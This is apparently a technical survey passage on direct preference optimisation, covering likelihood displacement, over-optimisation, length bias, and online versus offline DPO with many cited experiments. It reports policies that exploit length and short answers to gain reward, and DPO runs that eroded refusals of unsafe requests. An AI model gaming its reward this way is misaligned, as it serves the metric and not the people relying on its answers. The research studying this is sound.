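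To test this, Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence per token reached 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but the policy stayed close to the reference when β was much smaller. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide this effect because they rescale small gradients.

### What the comparisons leave open

In their 2024 study of DPO, IPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and one preferring y₂ to y₁. Nobody has compared y₃ with anything. The DPO loss on the two labels is

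−log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh),

which is lowest at h = 0. If the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, every policy that also gives them equal probability reaches that minimum. With β = 0.1:

| Probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ | Gap h | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | 1.386 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0 | 1.386 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 2.2 | 1.398 |

In the limit, the policy (0, 0, 1), which always gives the unjudged answer y₃, fits the data as well as (0.5, 0.5, 0). The labels are evidence that y₁ and y₂ are about equally good, but they contain no information about y₃, which could be excellent or gibberish.

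The same problem arises with larger datasets. The policy's change from the reference, log π − log π_ref, can be written as a vector with one entry for each possible answer to each prompt. Each comparison is a row of a matrix Q, with +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a row by the vector gives h for that comparison, and the loss depends on the policy only through these products. Since Q has far more columns than rows, the vector can change in many directions without affecting any h. These directions make up the null space of Q.

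Every prompt has one such direction, in which all its compared answers become less likely by the same factor and unseen answers gain the lost probability, as in the blue sky example. Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove that the loss can have infinitely many minima that give probability to unseen answers. Their example has a finite minimum because its labels contradict each other. A pair with a single label has no finite minimum, but at every value of h, both answers can still become less likely by the same factor without changing the loss.

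The proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted independently. In a real network, answers share parameters, so the path of training determines which of the equally good solutions the model approaches. Rafailov and colleagues studied this in a toy problem where a small recurrent network chose one of three options three times in a row, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three sequences, then trained it on one comparison. With all three losses, sequences outside the data gained a substantial share of the probability, often concentrated on a few of them. DPO's results varied a lot from run to run, as one would expect if many solutions fit equally well. The researchers chose the extreme case of a single comparison to exaggerate the effect of scarce data.

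They also suggest how errors about unseen text could spread within an answer. A DPO-trained model's internal score for a token can be interpreted as an estimate, Q, of the reward that token will lead to. The estimate for each step depends on β log Σ e^(Q/β), summed over every possible next token, including those that never occur at that point in the data. When β is small, this expression is close to the largest Q, so a single overrated token can inflate the estimates for earlier steps. Their experiments did not directly test this interpretation.

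Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, describe the same gap in another way. They prove that DPO's loss, which is derived from an objective that penalises drift on all possible answers, also follows from one that penalises drift only on the answers in the dataset. Under the second objective, the best policy gives every compared answer at most 1/e (about 37 per cent) of its reference probability, as long as some unseen answer has at least as high a reward.

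The figure comes from the KL formula. If t is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, the answer contributes π_ref · t log t to the divergence, and t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, where it is negative. In the full KL divergence, answers that gain probability add positive terms that outweigh the negative ones. If the sum leaves those answers out, making the compared answers less likely reduces the penalty. But the theorem concerns optimal policies and does not show that gradient training reaches one.

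### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Compared answers do lose probability in practice. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human comparisons of summaries for four passes through the data and tracked each preferred summary. Of those that had become less likely after the first pass, 99.63 per cent kept falling in every later one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a 410-million-parameter model trained on dialogue, both the preferred and the rejected answer can become less likely even as the gap between them widens.

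Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or conflicts between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

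In their explanation, a token's score is the product of its vector and the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors had one dimension measuring how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1. If only the internal state changes, a step of size 1 in that direction changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

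For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar the two answers in a pair are, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's internal states over each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. When the score is high, training that lowers the probability of the rejected answer is likely to lower that of the preferred one too. They trained models separately on subsets of 512 pairs from a public dataset, chosen at five levels of the score. The higher the score, the further the probability of the preferred answers fell, while with low-scoring pairs it rose. Earlier work had proposed measuring similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but this did not predict the falls.

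Ren and Sutherland offer another explanation, summarised in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), in which the pushes against rejected answers dominate DPO's updates and concentrate probability on whatever was already most likely. After the chosen and rejected answers diverge, the update at each later point in the rejected answer contains only a downward push on that answer's next token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at such a point, and the rejected answer continues with the third. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores lowers the third token's score by 0.9 and raises the other two by 0.7 and 0.2, in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02, so the second token becomes less likely even though the rejected answer didn't use it at that point.

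Pairs can also affect one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair changed the likelihood of answers with a similar meaning in other pairs, and suggests that this effect contributes to the fall. Training on thousands of pairs may therefore make a preferred answer less likely, even if training on its own pair alone would have made it more likely.

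### Whether the fall does harm

Rafailov and colleagues argue that a fall in the likelihood of preferred answers is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers before DPO, so those answers are roughly what the reference would write. The average of log(π/π_ref) over them is then close to −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of DPO and becomes negative once the policy differs from the reference.

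For example, suppose the reference produces two kinds of preferred answer to a prompt equally often, and training shifts the policy to 80 per cent of the better kind and 20 per cent of the other. The average log ratio over the preferred answers falls to −0.22 even though the policy has improved. In their experiments, the win rate rose at first as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only later, so some displacement was compatible with better summaries. They consider it necessary for improvement. The argument is weaker if other models wrote the preferred answers and the developer skipped the fine-tuning step.

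The clearest evidence of harm comes from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of answers to such requests, then trained each model on its own pairs to prefer refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Training on another model's answers cannot explain the drop, because each model wrote its own. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another, much like learning to prefer "No" to "Never". Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores on a length-adjusted version of CHES prevented the drop.

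Mathematics is also vulnerable, because most of the answers that could gain probability are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. In one set of experiments, *GroupDPO* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a variant of DPO that learns from groups of eight answers. At step 200, the model scored 74.2 per cent on MATH500, a test of competition problems. By step 1,139, it scored zero on that test and five others. With the same β and an added term that rewards the model for keeping the good answers likely, the final MATH500 score was 85.8 per cent.

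These results are compatible with Rafailov and colleagues' view. A summary can be good in many ways, so the probability that one good summary loses can easily go to another. Far fewer responses are refusals or correct solutions, so the probability that one of these loses is less likely to go to another. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well. The average likelihood of the preferred answers doesn't show which answers gained probability, so it can't be used to tell benign displacement from harmful displacement.

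A fall in the preferred answer's likelihood can still be a useful warning when few answers are acceptable. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 DPO configurations on agents that operate software tools for customer service. Some configurations widened the gap between right and wrong actions but made the right action less likely than before training. Checking that the preferred answer's log ratio was positive was a better way to choose a checkpoint than using the gap or the accuracy.

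### Win rates during one pass through the data

The most systematic measurements of over-optimisation in DPO come from Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who used small Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them on about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries. They trained each model size with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs of one epoch each. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against summaries from the dataset. With so few posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall shape of the curves is more reliable than any single difference.

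With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. When β was small, which let the policy move far from the reference, most runs did best after about a quarter of an epoch, or some 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The decline began before the model had trained on any comparison twice, so repeated examples cannot be the cause.

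IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC and stayed closer to the reference at the same β, as expected given its finite target for h. It still over-optimised in the smaller models, where its win rates also followed a hump-shaped curve.

Policy size affected over-optimisation more than it did for Gao and colleagues, who trained policies against a separate reward model. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model resisted better and showed little or no decline with IPO. Size probably mattered more because a DPO policy is also its own implicit reward model, so enlarging it improves the reward as well. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models reduced over-optimisation.

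Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the data are not enough to choose between the two. Plots for Gemma2-2B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue showed a similar decline.

Later work has found this pattern in newer and somewhat larger models. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO at β = 0.01 and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those the model wrote before DPO.

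| Epochs of DPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 34.7% |

The gain after one epoch barely exceeded the margin of error, but the drop after four epochs was large. A modified loss function that reduced the fall in the preferred answers' likelihood kept the win rate near 51 per cent throughout, which suggests that displacement contributed to the decline.

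*GroupDPO* shows a milder decline in scores, which occurs even with the extra term that keeps good answers likely. The paper compares scores at an earlier checkpoint with those at the last one, step 1,139, for several values of β.

| β | Earlier checkpoint | MATH500, earlier → last | AIME 2024, earlier → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Step 500 | 87.4 → 85.8 | 29.8 → 23.5 |
| 5 | Step 600 | 87.2 → 85.8 | 33.3 → 24.2 |
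| 10 | Step 600 | 87.4 → 86.6 | 33.3 → 29.4 |
| 15 | Step 1,100 | 86.6 → 87.2 | 29.6 → 26.5 |

The decline mostly shrank as β rose, in line with the earlier finding that loose limits do more damage. AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, has only 30 problems a year, so its scores are noisy. At β = 15, the score changed by 3 points in just 39 steps. If the researchers chose the earlier checkpoints because they scored high, the real decline is also somewhat smaller than the table shows.

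### Length as a shortcut

Raters often prefer longer answers, and a policy can learn to write more without writing better. In experiments by Park and colleagues, models trained with DPO wrote longer and longer answers, but their true win rate stopped improving after a certain point. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the fixed dataset, because the policy learns to separate the preferred answers in it from the rejected ones, and length is an easy feature to use.

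Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the implicit reward was about length. They sampled answers to held-out prompts from each model and fitted a straight line,

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = γ · (length of y) + error,

and recorded R², the share of the variation in the log ratio that length explains. It was higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and higher when the policy had to stay close to the reference. Their hypothesis is that a policy with limited capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest feature that separates the answers.

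Length cannot explain the whole decline. It explained the most when the policy stayed close to the reference, but over-optimisation was worst when the policy moved far from it. Adding a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not remove the hump in its win rate and may have made the hump worse. The penalty improved length-corrected win rates, but in part of the KL range the model did worse than one trained without it.

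Overly long answers remain a practical problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, notes that the usual methods of building preference data often favour them. The developers changed their data to counteract this in the model intended for everyday chat.

### Why the loss does not show when to stop

In supervised learning, developers often hold back some data and stop training when the loss on it begins to rise. This works poorly for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often each policy's implicit reward ranked preference pairs correctly and compared this accuracy with the policy's win rate. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and a weak positive one for IPO only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict the win rate, and neither did the loss.

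Accuracy and loss depend on answers already in the dataset, while the win rate depends on what the model writes. A policy can therefore rank two of the dataset's summaries correctly while giving most of its probability to summaries unlike either.

Newer and denser experiments give similar results. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) trained models of several sizes from one family with many combinations of settings. The settings that gave the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that gave the best benchmark results, and the best settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also consider validation loss an unreliable signal for early stopping.

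Comparing losses between runs can also mislead. The loss depends on β and h only through their product, so a gap of 10 at β = 0.1 gives the same loss as a gap of 100 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov shows pairs of runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences from the reference differ several-fold. Although offline DPO avoids sampling during training, a developer who wants to find the peak has to generate answers at several checkpoints and have people, a judge model or an automatic test assess them.

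### How much a fixed dataset can teach

Stopping training at the right time prevents the decline, but the preference pairs still limit how good the model can get. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. Better preferred answers consistently improved the trained model, whatever the quality of the rejected answers, which had relatively little effect. If this is right, a model that has learned all it can from the preferred answers needs better ones to keep improving.

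*Olmo 3* places more importance on the contrast between the two answers. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had already learned from so many worked solutions that imitating more of them, written by the stronger model Qwen3-32B, made it worse. Such solutions still helped when they were used as the preferred answers in DPO and paired with answers from a much weaker model with 0.6 billion parameters. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 69.6 to 74.6 per cent, and the score on a programming test rose from 67.8 to 75.1 per cent. A few results got worse, including a general mathematics test, which fell from 94.4 to 92.4 per cent.

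Offline DPO also brought large gains to a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model for everyday chat, raising its AIME 2024 score from 12.7 to 35.2 per cent. The findings on small Pythia models therefore do not rule out large gains from fixed pairs in larger models. But the developers trained for only one epoch, and they tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate because they found early stopping important.

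## What changes when the model generates the pairs it learns from

With a fixed dataset, DPO keeps training on the same answers even after the policy has stopped producing anything like them. Online DPO uses the same loss but samples its pairs from the current policy, so each pair compares two answers the model might give.

### One step of online DPO

Suppose a prompt again asks why the sky is blue. The current policy writes four answers, and a reward model scores them 1.3, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2. The answer that scored 1.3 becomes the preferred answer in the pair, the one that scored −0.2 becomes the rejected answer, and the other two go unused. One gradient step on the DPO loss, computed over this pair and the pairs from the other prompts in the batch, updates the policy. The updated policy then writes the answers for the next batch.

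Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple version of this loop in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They sampled two answers per prompt and used a separate language model to judge which was better. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because such judges can favour an answer for its position. When computing the gradient, they treated the two answers as fixed text and ignored the effect of changing the policy on which answers it samples. The update is therefore as simple as in offline DPO, and it doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to reduce noise.

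When the model generates its own pairs, training corrects a fault less often as the fault becomes rarer. If 20 per cent of the policy's answers ramble, at least one of four samples will ramble 59 per cent of the time, and training can make such answers less likely. Once only 1 per cent ramble, a set of four will include a rambling answer just 4 per cent of the time. In a fixed dataset, the rambling answer stays in its pair, and every pass lowers its probability further, even though the policy hardly ever writes it.

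### How many samples, and which two to pair

Sampling more answers per prompt makes a useful pair more likely. In mathematics, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and a pair needs one of each. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, two samples will include both a right and a wrong answer 18 per cent of the time, and eight samples will do so 57 per cent of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues paired one right and one wrong answer at random, and skipped the roughly half of their mathematics prompts that lacked one or the other. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one made no substantial difference.

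When a reward model gives graded scores, the usual rule is to pair the best answer with the worst, but this rule does not scale well with the number of samples. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the samples per prompt from 5 to 200 for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and win rates under this rule fluctuated or eventually fell. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 5 answers averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 averages about 2.7 below. Pairs with such extreme rejected answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which Xiao and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting.

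They then tried 21 combinations of positions in the score distribution. The most reliable choice paired an answer scoring two standard deviations above the mean with one scoring two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to general instructions. This was about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing two good answers, one and two standard deviations above the mean, gave 35 per cent.

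In practice, Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all the samples with the worst of a random five. With this method, win rates rose with the number of samples, up to a point. The worst of five is usually well within two standard deviations of the mean, so avoiding extreme outliers may matter more than choosing an answer at an exact distance from the mean. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites similar results for pairing the best answer with a random one instead of the worst. Xiao and colleagues drew all their samples before training, so their results may not fully apply to a loop that keeps generating new ones.

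### First results with an AI judge

Guo and colleagues trained a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. On summaries of Reddit posts, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO's win rate kept rising and passed offline DPO's after step 4,000. The researchers chose the best checkpoint of each method for the human evaluation, so offline DPO's late decline did not affect its results there.

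| Loss and task | Raters preferred online | Tie | Raters preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| DPO, helpful dialogue | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| DPO, harmless dialogue | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| IPO, summaries | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| SLiC, summaries | 71% | 27% | 2% |

The online models wrote longer answers, which raters often favour. But when the researchers grouped summaries by length, online DPO still scored higher within each group.

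A more serious difficulty is that the labels differed too. Offline DPO learned from human labels collected beforehand, while online DPO learned from labels supplied by PaLM 2-L. Online DPO beat offline DPO in 82 per cent of automatic comparisons when trained on PaLM 2-L's labels, but in 47 per cent when the smaller PaLM 2-S supplied them and 36 per cent when the labeller was the same size as the policy. Human raters put that last version about level with offline DPO, at 3.41 against 3.46 out of 5. A weak labeller could sometimes help, though. In a test on helpful dialogue, PaLM 2-XS labelled answers for the larger PaLM 2-S, and online DPO won 59 per cent of comparisons with offline DPO.

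### The same labels and the same loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave online and offline methods the same information about preferences. They trained an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model and used it to relabel four public datasets: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and Chat Arena, which contains side-by-side comparisons of chatbots. Their policies had 770 million parameters.

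The offline runs trained the policy on these labels with the IPO loss. For the online runs, the researchers first trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels. This model then labelled pairs that the current policy wrote, and the policy trained on them with the same IPO loss. Each online run used 4,000 batches of 32 fresh pairs, or 128,000 pairs in all. Tuning favoured the offline method, because the researchers tried several learning rates and values of β for it, with up to 20,000 steps, but barely tuned the online runs.

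Tang and colleagues used the gold model to compare each checkpoint with a strong fixed opponent, a policy trained online on the gold model's labels. They compared win rates at equal KL divergence because one method may move further from the starting model than the other.

With both methods and on all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. Online training generally did better at the same KL and reached a higher peak on every dataset. The difference in peaks was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two datasets. Training on newly generated answers therefore raised the policy's peak quality but did not prevent over-optimisation, partly because the fixed preference model labelled the policy's answers less accurately as training went on.

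The advantage is still puzzling, because the preference model learned only from labels that the offline policy also learned from. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations.

### What does not explain the gap

To test whether online training works better simply because it covers a wider range of answers, the researchers saved every pair from an online run. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces that run, apart from small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them, the policy did little better than when trained on the original dataset, except on Chat Arena, even though the answers and labels were the same as in the online run. Wider coverage alone was not enough, because each pair had been most useful to the policy that generated it.

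The match does not have to be exact. Shuffling the stream slightly did not change performance, which dropped only when the shuffling became substantial.

To test whether the fixed answers were too poor, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both answers in every pair, and the gold model labelled them. Offline training on these better answers improved the starting model only slightly, and the win rate stayed low. In theory, offline IPO should produce a policy better than the one that wrote its data, but here the result was much worse. They suspect the theory failed because it assumes the source policy gives every possible answer some probability, whereas a well-trained policy writes only a narrow range of answers.

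Accuracy at ranking answers was another possible explanation for the gap between online and offline policies. The separate preference models reached 70 to 90 per cent accuracy on their training data, while offline policies, used as classifiers through their implicit rewards, reached only 60 to 70 per cent on the fixed pairs. Online policies stayed below 50 per cent on those pairs but still wrote better answers. Among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate, as Rafailov and colleagues also found. An online policy has no fixed set of pairs to learn, because its samples change as it learns from each batch.

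The researchers also replaced IPO, which pushes the rejected answer down as well as the preferred one up, with a loss that only imitates the better of the two answers. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chat Arena. With this loss, however, offline training on the shuffled online pairs matched the online run, so coverage did explain the gap. A good answer can be worth imitating at any stage. The order of the pairs seems to matter mainly when training also pushes answers down, because the value of doing so depends on whether the policy would otherwise write them.

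Finally, they trained larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, using the same preference model. Peak win rates rose, and the advantage over shuffled online data shrank on two of the three tasks tested. The advantage over the original offline data shrank much more slowly. The largest of these policies is small by current standards, so it is unclear how large the gap would be in a frontier model.

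Chat Arena was an exception in several of these tests. Shuffled online data did nearly as well there as the online run, and with the imitation loss, ordinary offline training did as well or slightly better. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winning answers may be enough for this dataset. They did not test why it differs from the others.

### Why data close to the starting policy helped

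None of the five explanations fully accounted for the gap, but the researchers found a way to build better offline data in a further experiment. They varied which policies generated the two answers in a pair and had the gold model label them.

| Source of the two answers | Offline result |
|---|---|
| The original dataset, which the starting policy had learned to imitate | Among the best |
| Starting policy and online policy after 800 steps | Among the best |
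| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Poor |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both answers | Poor |

A pair helped only if at least one of its answers came from near the starting policy. When both came from later policies, a larger difference in quality did not help. An offline policy trained on answers close to its own can at least make one sound improvement, much as an online policy does in its first steps, but the data then become stale.

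Developers can use this finding without running an online loop. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training each Japanese model offline on its own answers. The developers sampled four answers per prompt from each fine-tuned model, had a judge model score them, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest for DPO.

### How stale the answers may be

A strictly online loop leaves some processors idle, so developers want to know how long they can reuse answers from an older copy of the policy.

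In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated enough answers for N updates at a time and varied N from 1 to 64. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries for 256 updates, so N = 64 meant only four batches of new answers. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold judgements. With PPO, the win rate was highest at N = 1, nearly the same at N = 2, and fell as N grew further. Stale answers slowed the PPO policy's progress but did not change how much quality it gained for a given amount of drift.

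Online DPO was slightly worse than PPO with perfectly fresh answers but far more robust to stale ones, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Larger policies were also more robust. At 410 million parameters, runs with N = 16 and N = 32 fell well short of the best result, while at 2.8 billion even N = 64 came close to it. A larger reward model did not make training more robust to stale answers.

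Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that imitating the better of two answers worked poorly with stale data, although Tang and colleagues found that the same kind of loss worked well with shuffled data. This may be because shuffling mixes in answers from later, better policies, while a long refresh interval supplies only answers from earlier, worse ones.

In their practical system, one set of processors generated answers with the latest weights while another trained the model on answers from the previous step. The system matched fully online training on summaries and was 25 per cent faster at 2.8 billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot, the saving was about 40 per cent, with equal quality as judged by GPT-4.

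Staleness also hurts newer models trained with other reinforcement learning methods. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested three algorithms on Qwen3-8B-Base. With all three, average accuracy after 1,600 updates fell as the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16.

### From offline to online on Llama 3.1

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in settings ranging from offline to online. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method now common for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. They ran GRPO only with freshly generated answers.

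A checker supplied the rewards for mathematics, and the Athene reward model supplied them for chat. The chat experiments used 1,000 real user prompts and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, two benchmarks of general instructions. GPT-4o was the judge for the chat scores below, and s is the number of updates between refreshes.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
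|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and about a quarter of it on AlpacaEval. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On Math500, these runs and GRPO differed by less than the margin of error. On chat, GRPO did better than online DPO on ArenaHard but worse on AlpacaEval, so neither has a clear advantage.

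The instability at s = 100 could also come from repeated pairs or a smaller β, so it does not prove that chat needs fresher answers than mathematics. A full pass through the 1,000 chat prompts took 32 updates, so an interval of 100 would have used each pair about three times. The mathematics set had over 250,000 problems, enough to avoid repetition within an interval. The chat runs used a β of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for mathematics.

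Training online on chat prompts alone raised chat scores but lowered Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths prompts together gave 57.3 on Math500, 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.1 on ArenaHard. The chat answers also grew longer during training, because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. To limit this effect, Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, and the AlpacaEval scores also correct for length.

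These results do not fit well with the hypothesis in *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) that a model's own answers help mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. The hypothesis drew partly on the small gap that Tang and colleagues found on Chat Arena, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues found a large advantage on open-ended chat. An important difference, however, is that *SIMPLEMIX* compares sources of data for DPO, while Lanchantin and colleagues kept renewing the data during training.

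### A moving reference and falling entropy

An online loop also requires choosing whether to keep the reference policy fixed at the starting model or refresh it during training. With a fixed reference, β penalises the policy's total distance from the starting model, rather than only the distance since the last refresh. If the reference is refreshed at every update, the gap h is zero at the start of each step, so all pairs have equal weight and nothing pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

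Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed for chat but updated it for mathematics. With a fixed reference, online mathematics runs were more likely to collapse into very short answers, and the reward on held-out problems fell. Early in training, the model's short answers were right more often than its long ones, so it could easily gain reward by shortening its answers. In stable runs, answers slowly grew longer. They also found that DPO training often diverged suddenly, though a larger stabilising constant in the Adam optimiser made this less common.

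The probability of the preferred answers did not fall much in these runs, unlike in many offline runs, so adding a term that rewards the model for keeping those answers likely did not help.

Entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, did fall substantially in mathematics with semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO showed no such drop, but the researchers may have missed one because they measured entropy on the training answers, which the current offline policy had not written. Entropy fell less on chat, possibly because a reward model gives graded scores and not just right or wrong. Rewarding entropy, at several strengths, did not reliably keep it stable. Low entropy is a particular problem for online training because a policy that writes nearly the same answer every time provides few differences to learn from.

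### When offline training keeps up

Outside answers can be more useful than a model's own when the model is still weak. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained a lightly fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on its own pairs and on pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The stronger model's pairs gave a significantly higher length-controlled win rate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been trained more thoroughly, the models' own pairs worked better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) similarly concludes that the kind of pairs a model needs changes during training.

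Offline training can also give better results than online training when the labels come from a weak model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weaker annotator to train Qwen2.5-3B and got consistently better results offline. The annotator had trained on answers that resembled the offline ones but not the policy's fresh ones. Like the results of Guo and colleagues with small judges, this suggests that fresh answers help only if the annotator can judge them.

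Cost can also be a reason to train offline. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers difficult questions through many rounds of web search. In a trial of GRPO, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained the agent to imitate 33,000 successful searches, then used offline DPO on 21,000 pairs sampled from the resulting model.

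OffSeeker scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of web research in Chinese. WebSailor-32B, a larger agent that the OffSeeker paper describes as trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5, but WebExplorer-8B, which was trained online and is similar in size to OffSeeker, scored 31.8. Most of OffSeeker's score came from imitation, which had already brought it to 24.2 before DPO. The benefit of online training varied widely among other agents on this test. It raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter WebSailor model from 28.3 to 44.1, while the score of the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

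## Why fresh samples help without deliberate exploration

Tang and colleagues gave online and offline training the same preference information, and the online policy did better even though its training included no deliberate search for unfamiliar answers. It used passive exploration, in which new answers arise only by chance as the policy samples from its current distribution. Several proofs suggest why this can be enough, but they reach different conclusions about how much fresh samples help because they use different assumptions and measures of success.

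### Coverage everywhere, or only near the reference

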